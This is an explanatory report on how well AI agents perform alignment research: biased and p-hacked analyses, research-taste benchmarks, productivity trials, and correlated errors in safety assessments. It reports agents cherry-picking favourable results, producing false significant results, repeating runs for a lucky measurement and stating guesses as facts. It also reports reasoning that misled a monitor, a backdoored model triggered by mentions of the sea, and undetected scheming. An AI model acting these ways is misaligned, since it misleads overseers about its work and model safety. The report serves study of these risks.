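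It is sometimes reasonable for an agent to use prior knowledge when interpreting a result, since a surprising claim needs more evidence. But a researcher who asks what an experiment shows will usually weigh the answer against other evidence afterwards. If the agent has already done this, the researcher unknowingly counts the same belief twice. A safety team could guard against this by labeling the two models in an experiment A and B until the analysis is finished. This takes a minute, although an agent might still guess which model is which.

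An agent's written conclusion can also change when its estimates barely do. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates that clearly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other. Both increases were within the margin of error, but the first agent's verdict on the hypothesis still flipped. A reviewer with ten minutes would do better to read the table of estimates than the summary.

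In other settings, the numbers themselves are unreliable. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) includes a simulation in which every true effect was zero, so a single analysis planned in advance should give a "significant" result about 5% of the time. In one open-ended version, Claude Sonnet reported a significant result 74% of the time, and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time. Running 15 independent analyses and reporting any significant result would produce false positives about as often as Opus did. The rates varied a good deal with the model and the task, so these figures don't apply to every experiment.

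A more capable model isn't necessarily less biased. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 models on simulated data about hospital mergers, and those most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often the most easily swayed by hints about the desired answer. Reading an agent's reasoning may not help a weak reviewer. In a different setting, Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that models' justifications for breaking their instructions misled a small monitor that had judged the answers correctly when it saw them without the reasoning.

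People also reach different conclusions from the same data, and *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that agents reproduce much of this variation. With agents, a team can run the same analysis 20 times and see how much the answer varies, which would be far too expensive with people. If 11 runs find an effect and nine don't, the team knows not to rely on any single run.

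Agents also make bad choices that don't come from a bias towards a particular result. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk about two open-source research systems, describes agents that chose easy benchmarks, let test data leak into training and picked out favourable results afterwards. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the results. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But the authors gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 4 for quality, because the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reasons and drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

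## Can AI judge which safety research is worth doing?

A bad choice of project can waste months of good experiments. Researchers call the ability to choose projects well *research taste*. It is hard to test because nobody has the right answers. A team would have to carry out two proposals to learn which was better, and even then it might take years to see which one made AI systems safer.

Tests of taste therefore tend to compare a model's choices with experts' opinions, and experts disagree. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* describes an early study of machine-learning ideas in which human judges were consistent only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers of finished papers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reached 71.9%. Experts can also be wrong when they agree. In the Diplomacy study, the hypotheses that experts liked best were the least likely to pass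 the test.

### How ten researchers made an answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) introduced a benchmark of how well models judge proposals for safety research. The researchers started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to these proposals, and the researchers added some of their own. One question was what research would help if a model's defences against prompt injection score well on benchmarks but new kinds of attack still get through. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions.

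Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the results. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (as good as a full-time safety researcher's) and rated their own confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not joined that researcher's discussion.

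| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. Baig and colleagues got from 53% to 68% by counting only the judgements that researchers still felt strongly about after discussion, and only those were clearly better than chance. Talking to a colleague may have shown researchers which of their opinions they had good reason to hold. But the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so it has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the rise from 59% among confident researchers could be luck.

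Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can fix either problem in a minute. Other disagreements were harder to settle. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.

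For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and whose scores differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

To estimate human accuracy, they took a score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the answer key 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs of proposals where a single other researcher had scored both.

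The filtering makes the key more reliable, but it also removes the close calls, where a team would probably most like a second opinion.

### Is 60% better than guessing?

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Scores ranged from 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Because the test used so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so Fable 5's result was only just distinguishable from chance.

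The evidence is even weaker because Fable 5's 60% is the best of 19 scores. If 19 models had preferences unrelated to the researchers', we would expect the highest score on 92 pairs to be close to 60% by chance. One good reason to think Fable 5 wasn't just lucky is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Its score also rose with longer reasoning, from 46% to 58%, in a version of the test where the model scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions.

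Models that are strong at other work can still be bad at judging which safety research is worth doing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE. The lowest score, 41%, could easily be noise, so it isn't a reason to do the opposite of what that model recommends.

Models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to, and this caused some of their mistakes. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. That is only about three pairs, but a team could easily try hiding the question. It could also show each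 pair in both orders, since swapping the order changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

Critics of the benchmark object that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent about six minutes assessing each proposal alone and four discussing it, which is very little for deciding how somebody should spend four months. The models usually wrote no more than a few thousand tokens, apparently without searching the web. The researchers' 77% also came after they had discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models had no chance to do, so a model might compare better with a researcher working alone.

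### Guessing which experiments the authors ran

Another way to test taste is to see whether models propose the same experiments as good researchers. In one test, seven models saw the main finding of a recent safety paper and had to predict the follow-up experiments, which the testers had removed. Each model could make up to 64 proposals, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any matched a hidden experiment.

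The results varied more between papers than between models. Between them, the models proposed all eight hidden experiments for one paper, 11 of 12 for another and seven of nine for a third, but only two of seven for the fourth.

That fourth paper was about models that misbehave only in certain contexts. The models had been trained on recipes, some of which contained poisonous fish. They behaved well in standard tests but gave harmful answers when a prompt mentioned the sea. Five of the seven hidden experiments connected this behaviour to inoculation prompting, a technique in which the training prompt openly asks for bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. No model proposed this connection. When the testers revealed one of the five experiments as a hint, three leading models proposed the most similar of the others in only about one run in four.

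Newer models did no better. With 64 proposals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered more experiments on average than the newer Fable 5 on every paper, and no model did best on all four papers. Each average is from only four runs, so small differences between models mean little.

A researcher who works on similar tests pointed out that the published results wrongly listed Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorised a paper that came out that December. The tester conceded that the memorisation check was poor. The critic didn't think any model had memorised the papers, and worried more about the small number of papers and whether the prompts had drawn out the models' best performance.

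A more basic objection is that authors could often have taken several reasonable directions. For the fish paper, one model suggested giving the trained model to a red-teamer who hadn't seen the training data, to see whether they could find the trigger. The experiment was good but scored nothing because the authors hadn't run it. The test would be fairer if it included only experiments that a paper needs to support its main claim.

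Even when a model recovers most of the experiments, someone still has to read a long list of proposals. At best, GPT-5.5 recovered about nine of the 12 experiments with 64 proposals. Reading those at two minutes each takes over two hours, and an experienced researcher might have thought of the obvious ones in less time.

### Do models notice a bad research plan?

Before comparing the importance of two proposals, a team might ask whether each one could work at all. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge this, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions by removing the results. Proposals counted as sound or weak based on the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the original papers. The models had to spot problems such as unfair comparisons or measures that don't fit the hypothesis.

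| Average of 12 models | Sound proposals approved | Weak proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved almost everything. About 58% of all the proposals were sound, compared with only 63% of those that an average model approved. The strict prompt told models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. They became harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one.

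The strict prompt affected models very differently. GPT-5.4 had been the best judge under the standard prompt, but under the strict one it rejected every sound proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, approving 66% of the sound proposals and 28% of the weak ones. A team that wants to use a model as a filter should therefore test the exact prompt on proposals whose quality the team already knows.

The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had read the full papers. They could have given a low score to a good plan that was carried out badly, and a model that approved the plan would then be marked wrong. To check, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing any results. Models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak. None of the proposals was chosen for its relevance to safety. The newest models tested, such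 as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are now several versions old.

### Why do models do better when results can be measured?

Models look far more capable in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a benchmark that gives a model a research problem, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts, and measures how well it chooses experiments. The tested model describes an experiment without writing any code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiment and reports the results, and the tested model then decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one GPU.

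Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and had at least two attempt each of the eight tasks under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, a model this efficient would reach it in about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the GPU, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

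Claude Opus 5 performed near chance on the TASTE benchmark, but it roughly matched the experts on four of the tasks in the TasteVal benchmark, with an efficiency of 1.12.

TasteVal lets the model try an idea, see its score within minutes and change course, much like the agents that searched for training methods. The model therefore doesn't have to pick the best idea in advance, and trying a poor one only wastes some GPU time. TASTE requires the model to judge a whole project from its description, without any score as feedback.

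Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four tasks, so that models had to work out how to measure progress. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their own scores. But efficiency fell by about half, as we would expect if much of the models' success depends on quick feedback.

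Experts were still better at telling real results from noise. The strongest ones first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Failing to repeat experiments does limited harm when a hidden test set exposes false improvements at the end, but many safety projects have no such test.

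The best results didn't require very original ideas either. A model classified 540 of the final submissions by how new their methods were, and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human submissions. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste.

### Is framing the question the last bottleneck?

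Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that execution no longer holds alignment research back. Writing in March, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. The remaining difficulty would be turning a vague concern into a precise question and deciding which questions matter.

"Deceptive alignment", for example, is the worry that a model might behave well only to avoid being corrected. To test for it, somebody has to define it precisely enough and be confident that the test measures the original worry rather than something easier to measure. Africa thinks an AI system can suggest 20 definitions, but a person has to recognise the right one. Africa guessed that this kind of help might double a researcher's productivity, and expected no larger change within 18 months, or by September 2027.

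If this is right, good judgement becomes more valuable as execution gets easier, because each decision directs more work. Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for people who mainly implement other people's ideas and instead invest in researchers who are good at setting directions. The argument relies mostly on conversations with researchers, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence on framing questions "thin".

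Some later evidence is consistent with this. Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In alignment, Anthropic's agents needed no human research direction for failures that benchmarks already measure, but people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that in all research with a numerical score, humans still have to decide which numbers are worth improving and why.

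*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a different weakness. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human researchers in four fields. The models chose many of the same tasks and methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI ones furthest behind on likelihood of success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so they probably weren't brilliant directions that people had overlooked.

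This suggests that models have more trouble with the plan than with the topic. That may still fit Africa's view, because Africa's idea of framing a question includes designing an experiment that would reveal something important about a threat. A model that picks "deception" as a topic but can't find a promising way to study it has arguably failed to frame the question.

Another study is evidence against the idea that judgement will be slow to automate. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) had models sort pitches for management research into four levels of quality. Ordinary frontier models were right 31% of the time and panels of journal editors 42%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Models that the researchers trained on past journal decisions did better than both the ordinary models and the editors.

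Taste may therefore be easier to teach than to put into words, at least in fields with a long record of decisions to learn from. Alignment research has a much shorter record, and 92 pairs are far too few to train on. A model trained this way would also learn reviewers' fashions and blind spots. That is a bigger problem in safety research, where a popular approach could fail on more capable systems.

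Africa's description of the present still looks about right. The 18-month forecast is less certain, because it depends on nobody finding a good way to train models on this kind of judgement.

### What is a 60% adviser worth?

Suppose a researcher picks the better of two proposals 77% of the time, a model does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When the two agree, which happens in 55% of cases, the researcher is right 83% of the time. When they disagree, the researcher is still right 69% of the time. The researcher should therefore stick with their own choice either way. At most, a disagreement is a reason to read the proposals again.

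The advice could change the decision when the researcher is nearly undecided. Someone with a 55% chance of being right would do better to follow a model that is right 60% of the time. But the 60% was measured on pairs with a clear winner, and the model is probably less accurate on close calls. Its accuracy on those would also be very hard to measure, since researchers barely agree with each other about them.

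A researcher who let the model choose, and read neither proposal, would lose more time than they saved. The fellowship projects behind TASTE were planned to last four months. If picking the worse proposal wasted even a tenth of that, or about eight working days, then choosing correctly 60% of the time instead of 77% would waste an average of 11 hours per choice. At the pace of the researchers in TASTE, two people can read and discuss both proposals in about 40 minutes of combined time.

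An AI adviser with weak judgment is more useful when nobody would otherwise read the proposals. If an agent produces 1,000 ideas overnight and a team has time for 20, even a slightly informed selection is better than a random one.

When people read the proposals themselves, asking a model for specific problems will probably help them more than asking which proposal is better. About a third of the disagreements in TASTE came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work. If a model links to a paper as evidence that the proposed experiment has already been run, checking takes the reader a couple of minutes and could save months of work if the warning is correct. Nobody seems to have measured how often such warnings about safety proposals are right.

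## How much time do researchers save in practice?

An assistant that saves two hours on one task may add little to a month's research, because people also change what they work on. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, therefore separates two kinds of gain. *Speed uplift* is how many times longer the same tasks would take without AI. *Value uplift* is how many times more valuable the finished work is with AI than without it.

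In an example from METR, an academic spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long to build without AI. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks (0.9 + 30 × 0.1), so the speed uplift is 3.9 even if nobody visits the website. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it quick. Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives examples from work, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check (Kwa, 2026).

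Speed uplift also depends on whether we time the tasks people did before AI or the tasks they do with it. In another of METR's examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents, which take an hour each, and changes to shared code, which take five hours without AI and one hour with it. Before AI, the engineer finished four documents and 80% of one code change. AI would cut that work to 4.8 hours, a speed gain of 67%. With AI, the engineer finishes four of each in a day, which would have taken 24 hours without it, a speed gain of 200%. If the two kinds of work are worth most in combination, the gain in value is 124% by METR's formula. An engineer asked "how much faster are you?" could honestly answer 67% or 200%, but neither figure matches the gain in value.

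The gain in value falls between the other two only if people know which tasks AI speeds up and plan their time accordingly, which a group of experienced programmers failed to do in early 2025.

### A trial in which AI slowed people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models.

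In METR (2025), developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. METR considers the evidence for the gap between the believed and measured effects stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, because the confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero.

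The developers could ignore the AI on any task where they expected it not to help. A developer who always knew when it would help should have lost no time, so misplaced confidence in the AI probably caused part of the slowdown. Their forecasts predicted quite well which tasks would take longest, with or without AI, so they weren't bad at estimating in general.

Becker and colleagues analysed 84 hours of screen recordings, labelling what the developers were doing about every ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

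Checking explains only part of the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, reviewing and cleaning up takes about 11 of those minutes and waiting takes about five. Without either, the task would still take about 103 minutes. Developers also spent time on prompts and were idle a little more often, and the time they saved on coding didn't make up for this.

The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict unwritten standards. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. Safety researchers face similar conditions when they change a big training codebase, but not when they write a new script to test an idea. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects.

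### Why the repeat didn't settle the question

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including coding agents.

| Trial | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

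METR believes AI probably was saving developers more time by early 2026, but calls these results only very weak evidence of how much. The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, and those tasks would have shown a large saving. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

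Even the timing became unreliable, because developers who left an agent running worked on something else and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken them.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers matter. AI saved 6% of the time across the whole dataset, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled the ones that gained most, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD warns that this is a rough guess. It relies on the tasks people submitted, so it can't account for unsubmitted ones, such as a 20-hour job that AI does in two.

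Both trials also timed only the person doing the task. *Online* measures from companies suggest that some of the time saved may become extra work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the software company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A safety team that asked only the people writing the code would miss these increases.

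### What do 349 people think they gain?

Because trials had become so difficult, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported a speed uplift of 3x. METR asked about value uplift in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. On one of these questions, respondents estimated their value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

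We would expect the lower figures for value if people were spending some of their time on Cadillac tasks. But there are good reasons to doubt all of these numbers. In the early-2025 trial, developers overestimated their savings by about 40 percentage points. The survey's figure of 1.3 for March 2025 is close to the speedup those developers believed they were getting at the time, when AI was actually slowing them down. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI.

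METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed a value uplift of at least 10 on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more claims and had too little information about another two. Only one person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspects that this person's output grew more in quantity than in value.

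METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff gave more realistic answers because they knew about the earlier trial. They might also be overcorrecting, or their work might suit AI less well.

### What the AI companies report

The laboratories' own surveys report higher numbers. In August 2025, 132 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported an average productivity gain of about 50%, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. They also said 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't otherwise have been done. Some of this extra work was presumably valuable, but all of it counts fully towards speed.

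By April 2026, the figure was much higher. Anthropic's technical staff reported productivity gains averaging about 4× compared with working without AI, according to the system card (the safety report that comes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. But testing promising ideas still takes large amounts of computing power, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It calculated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times larger.

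Anthropic also followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but it was smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is still useful, but counting it as an independent discovery would overestimate the time saved.

Estimates of such gains can leave out the time users spend checking the model's work. In one example from the system card, a user asked the model for a technical tutorial and caught four factual errors in it. The user asked for a fact-check twice and still found mistakes afterwards. In another case, the model finished an optimisation task and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement.

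The 4× figure is also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that the figure's meaning is unclear to the public, but that asking employees and managers is still among the best ways to measure such gains. In May, METR (2026) criticised a different Anthropic survey, from the company's February risk report, for its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

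Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from how much code people produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI has sped up nothing else, a standard economic model implies that their total output has risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI code may be longer than human code that does the same job. Kwa roughly estimates that it is 1.83 times as long. Adjusting for this and treating less important code separately lowers the estimate to around 2. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

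This method also assumes that people spend their time where it adds the most value, but Kwa admits that some may write more code because it has become fun. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

The latest evidence concerns the pace of Anthropic's progress rather than the time researchers save. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR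 found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company had not seen AI double the pace of its research for a sustained period. The model still often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and failed to verify important claims. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a newer staff survey, even though METR (2026) considers Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers.

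### Do safety researchers save as much?

Nobody seems to have timed safety researchers working with and without AI. The closest thing to a measurement is METR's survey, in which its staff reported a low value uplift, but this is only their own opinion.

In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher corrects an earlier forecast that making safety research ten times faster would take dangerously capable AI. The researcher's team was developing parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a model into simpler parts. It spent most of its time trying a method on toy models with many different settings, studying the results, adjusting the method and starting again. It now seemed to the researcher that agents could run many of these cycles themselves while people reviewed the most interesting results. After 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools, even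 without better models, the work might go three to five times as fast as it had a year earlier.

Two months later, the researcher lowered this estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, where experiments took more than three hours instead of less than one and the results were harder to interpret. More of the work was now thinking about which versions of the method made sense. The researcher stood by the higher estimate for the earlier work, and still thought AI would help more than they had originally believed.

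A calculation with invented percentages shows why the change mattered so much. If running and adjusting experiments fills 75% of a researcher's week, and agents take over all of it, the work goes four times as fast. If it fills 40%, the work goes at most about 1.7 times as fast. The revised forecast is close to Africa's guess that AI might double an alignment researcher's productivity, but neither is a measurement.

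Another researcher replied that people do waste a ridiculous amount of time on routine work, but that this work isn't easy to automate. This researcher had already sped up their own experiments, and expected better infrastructure to help more than handing work to agents. An agent will look more useful when compared with a researcher who has clumsy tools, even though an ordinary script could have saved some of the same time.

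### What would a trial of safety tasks have to record?

A trial would need at least four quantities, and METR's first trial is a useful starting point for all of them.

| Quantity | In METR's early-2025 trial | In a trial of safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | Developers reported it for tasks without AI | The same, with good ordinary tools |
| Checking time | Combined with clean-up, from screen recordings | Recorded separately, including colleagues' time |
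| Repair time | Part of clean-up and of the time after code review | Recorded separately |
| Errors found later | Strict code review made them rare | A later review of work done with and without AI |

Trials should record checking time and repair time separately, because researchers have to check every output but repair only the bad ones. They should also record the time researchers spend writing instructions. If an agent works for six hours while the researcher does something else, the trial should count only the minutes the researcher spends on the task.

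Errors that surface later are the hardest to record. The open-source projects in METR's trial had maintainers who rejected poor work, so a finished task had met a known standard. Safety experiments often have no equivalent check. Reviewers would have to re-examine the results months later, without knowing which ones had involved AI, and record how much work each error had wasted. They would have to search the work done without AI just as thoroughly, or AI would look worse only because they had looked harder for its mistakes.

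The organisers would also have to stop people from holding back the tasks they most want AI for. METR suggests shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would also exclude Cadillac tasks. But researchers wouldn't choose what to work on, so the trial could measure speed but not the full gain in value.

A trial like this would be expensive. METR's 246 tasks took about 490 hours, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour, and the result had a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Halving that margin would take around four times as many tasks, or about $300,000 in pay, not including the work of checking for later errors. If the follow-up lasted six months, newer models would probably have replaced the ones in the trial by the time the results came out.

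## What if neither the AI nor the reviewer sees the error?

A second group of reviewers re-examining AI-assisted work months later would still miss any error they couldn't recognise. In May 2026, Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that automated alignment research could contain many such errors, and that these could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that researchers could mistakenly believe they have aligned the next model. This could happen even without sabotage by the AI, which the paper sets aside. It also sets aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the model, because the researchers would then at least know they had failed.

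### What does a safety assessment have to show?

Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan like Leike's, in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. Before releasing a new model, developers need an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment might be a long technical document or one person's judgement. It has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If developers put the risk at 1% for each of 100 models, about one of them should turn out to be scheming.

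Developers can't safely test whether a new model would cause serious harm by giving it a chance to do so. They therefore measure substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests or the behaviour of small models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Somebody then has to judge how much these results reveal about the new model. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the fuzzy tasks that are *hard to supervise* because human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

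Developers clearly depend on substitutes, and the claim about human judgement has some experimental support. In TASTE, safety researchers agreed about which proposals were better only about as often as chance, unless they felt strongly after discussing them. But they were choosing projects, and nobody seems to have tested how well experts judge whether a model is safe. Disagreement is also different from a shared bias, which leads experts to agree and so prevents the argument that might have exposed the mistake.

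One shared mistake that Bowkis and colleagues mention is the aether, the invisible medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists abandoned it after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. They had shared the error for decades, but they could run experiments that exposed it.

### Ten papers with one assumption

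A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory, for example that an AI assistant's behaviour comes from a character it learned to play in training. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers fail.

As a made-up example, suppose a team initially puts the chance that a model is scheming at 20%. A harmless model would pass the test in each of ten papers, and a scheming model would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has only about one chance in 1,000 of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the estimated risk to about 0.02%.

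Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. Ten passes reduce the risk only to 2.5%, which is 100 times higher than the team thought. Another 990 papers based on the same theory would bring it down to 2.4%.

People make this mistake without AI too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from a period when house prices were rising, and many of the loans then failed together. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research because copies of one model share the same weights and training data. AI can also produce far more papers, which leaves more connections between papers to find. Some are obvious, such as two papers that use the same interpretability technique. Others may exist only among groups of papers, with no link between any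 two of them.

Anthropic's August experiments, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), provide some evidence that agents think alike. When the agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

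Agents can choose the same method without making the same mistakes. These agents could also read each other's results, so their choices may not have been independent, and they changed methods on two of the failures when another approach did better. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature, which human researchers read too. Human researchers' ideas were no more original than the agents' winning methods, scoring 36 for novelty on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents. Three cheap proof judges missed the same errors, which is more direct evidence that AI reviewers make the same mistakes. Whether AI research is more correlated than human research is still unknown.

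### Are AI errors harder to spot than human ones?

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also make undetected errors, so much of their argument depends on AI errors being harder to detect than human ones. They give several reasons to expect this.

Training is one source of errors that both the AI and the reviewer miss. If people reward an agent for research that looks right to them, the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Sycophancy is a similar effect of training on approval. Models can learn to agree with people because people often approve of answers that match their views.

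Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could let the model being tested recognize the test. A reviewer checking the code for bugs could easily overlook the file name. Reviewers will also be more rushed if agents produce far more research than people do. Eventually, the research might rely on concepts that people can't understand.

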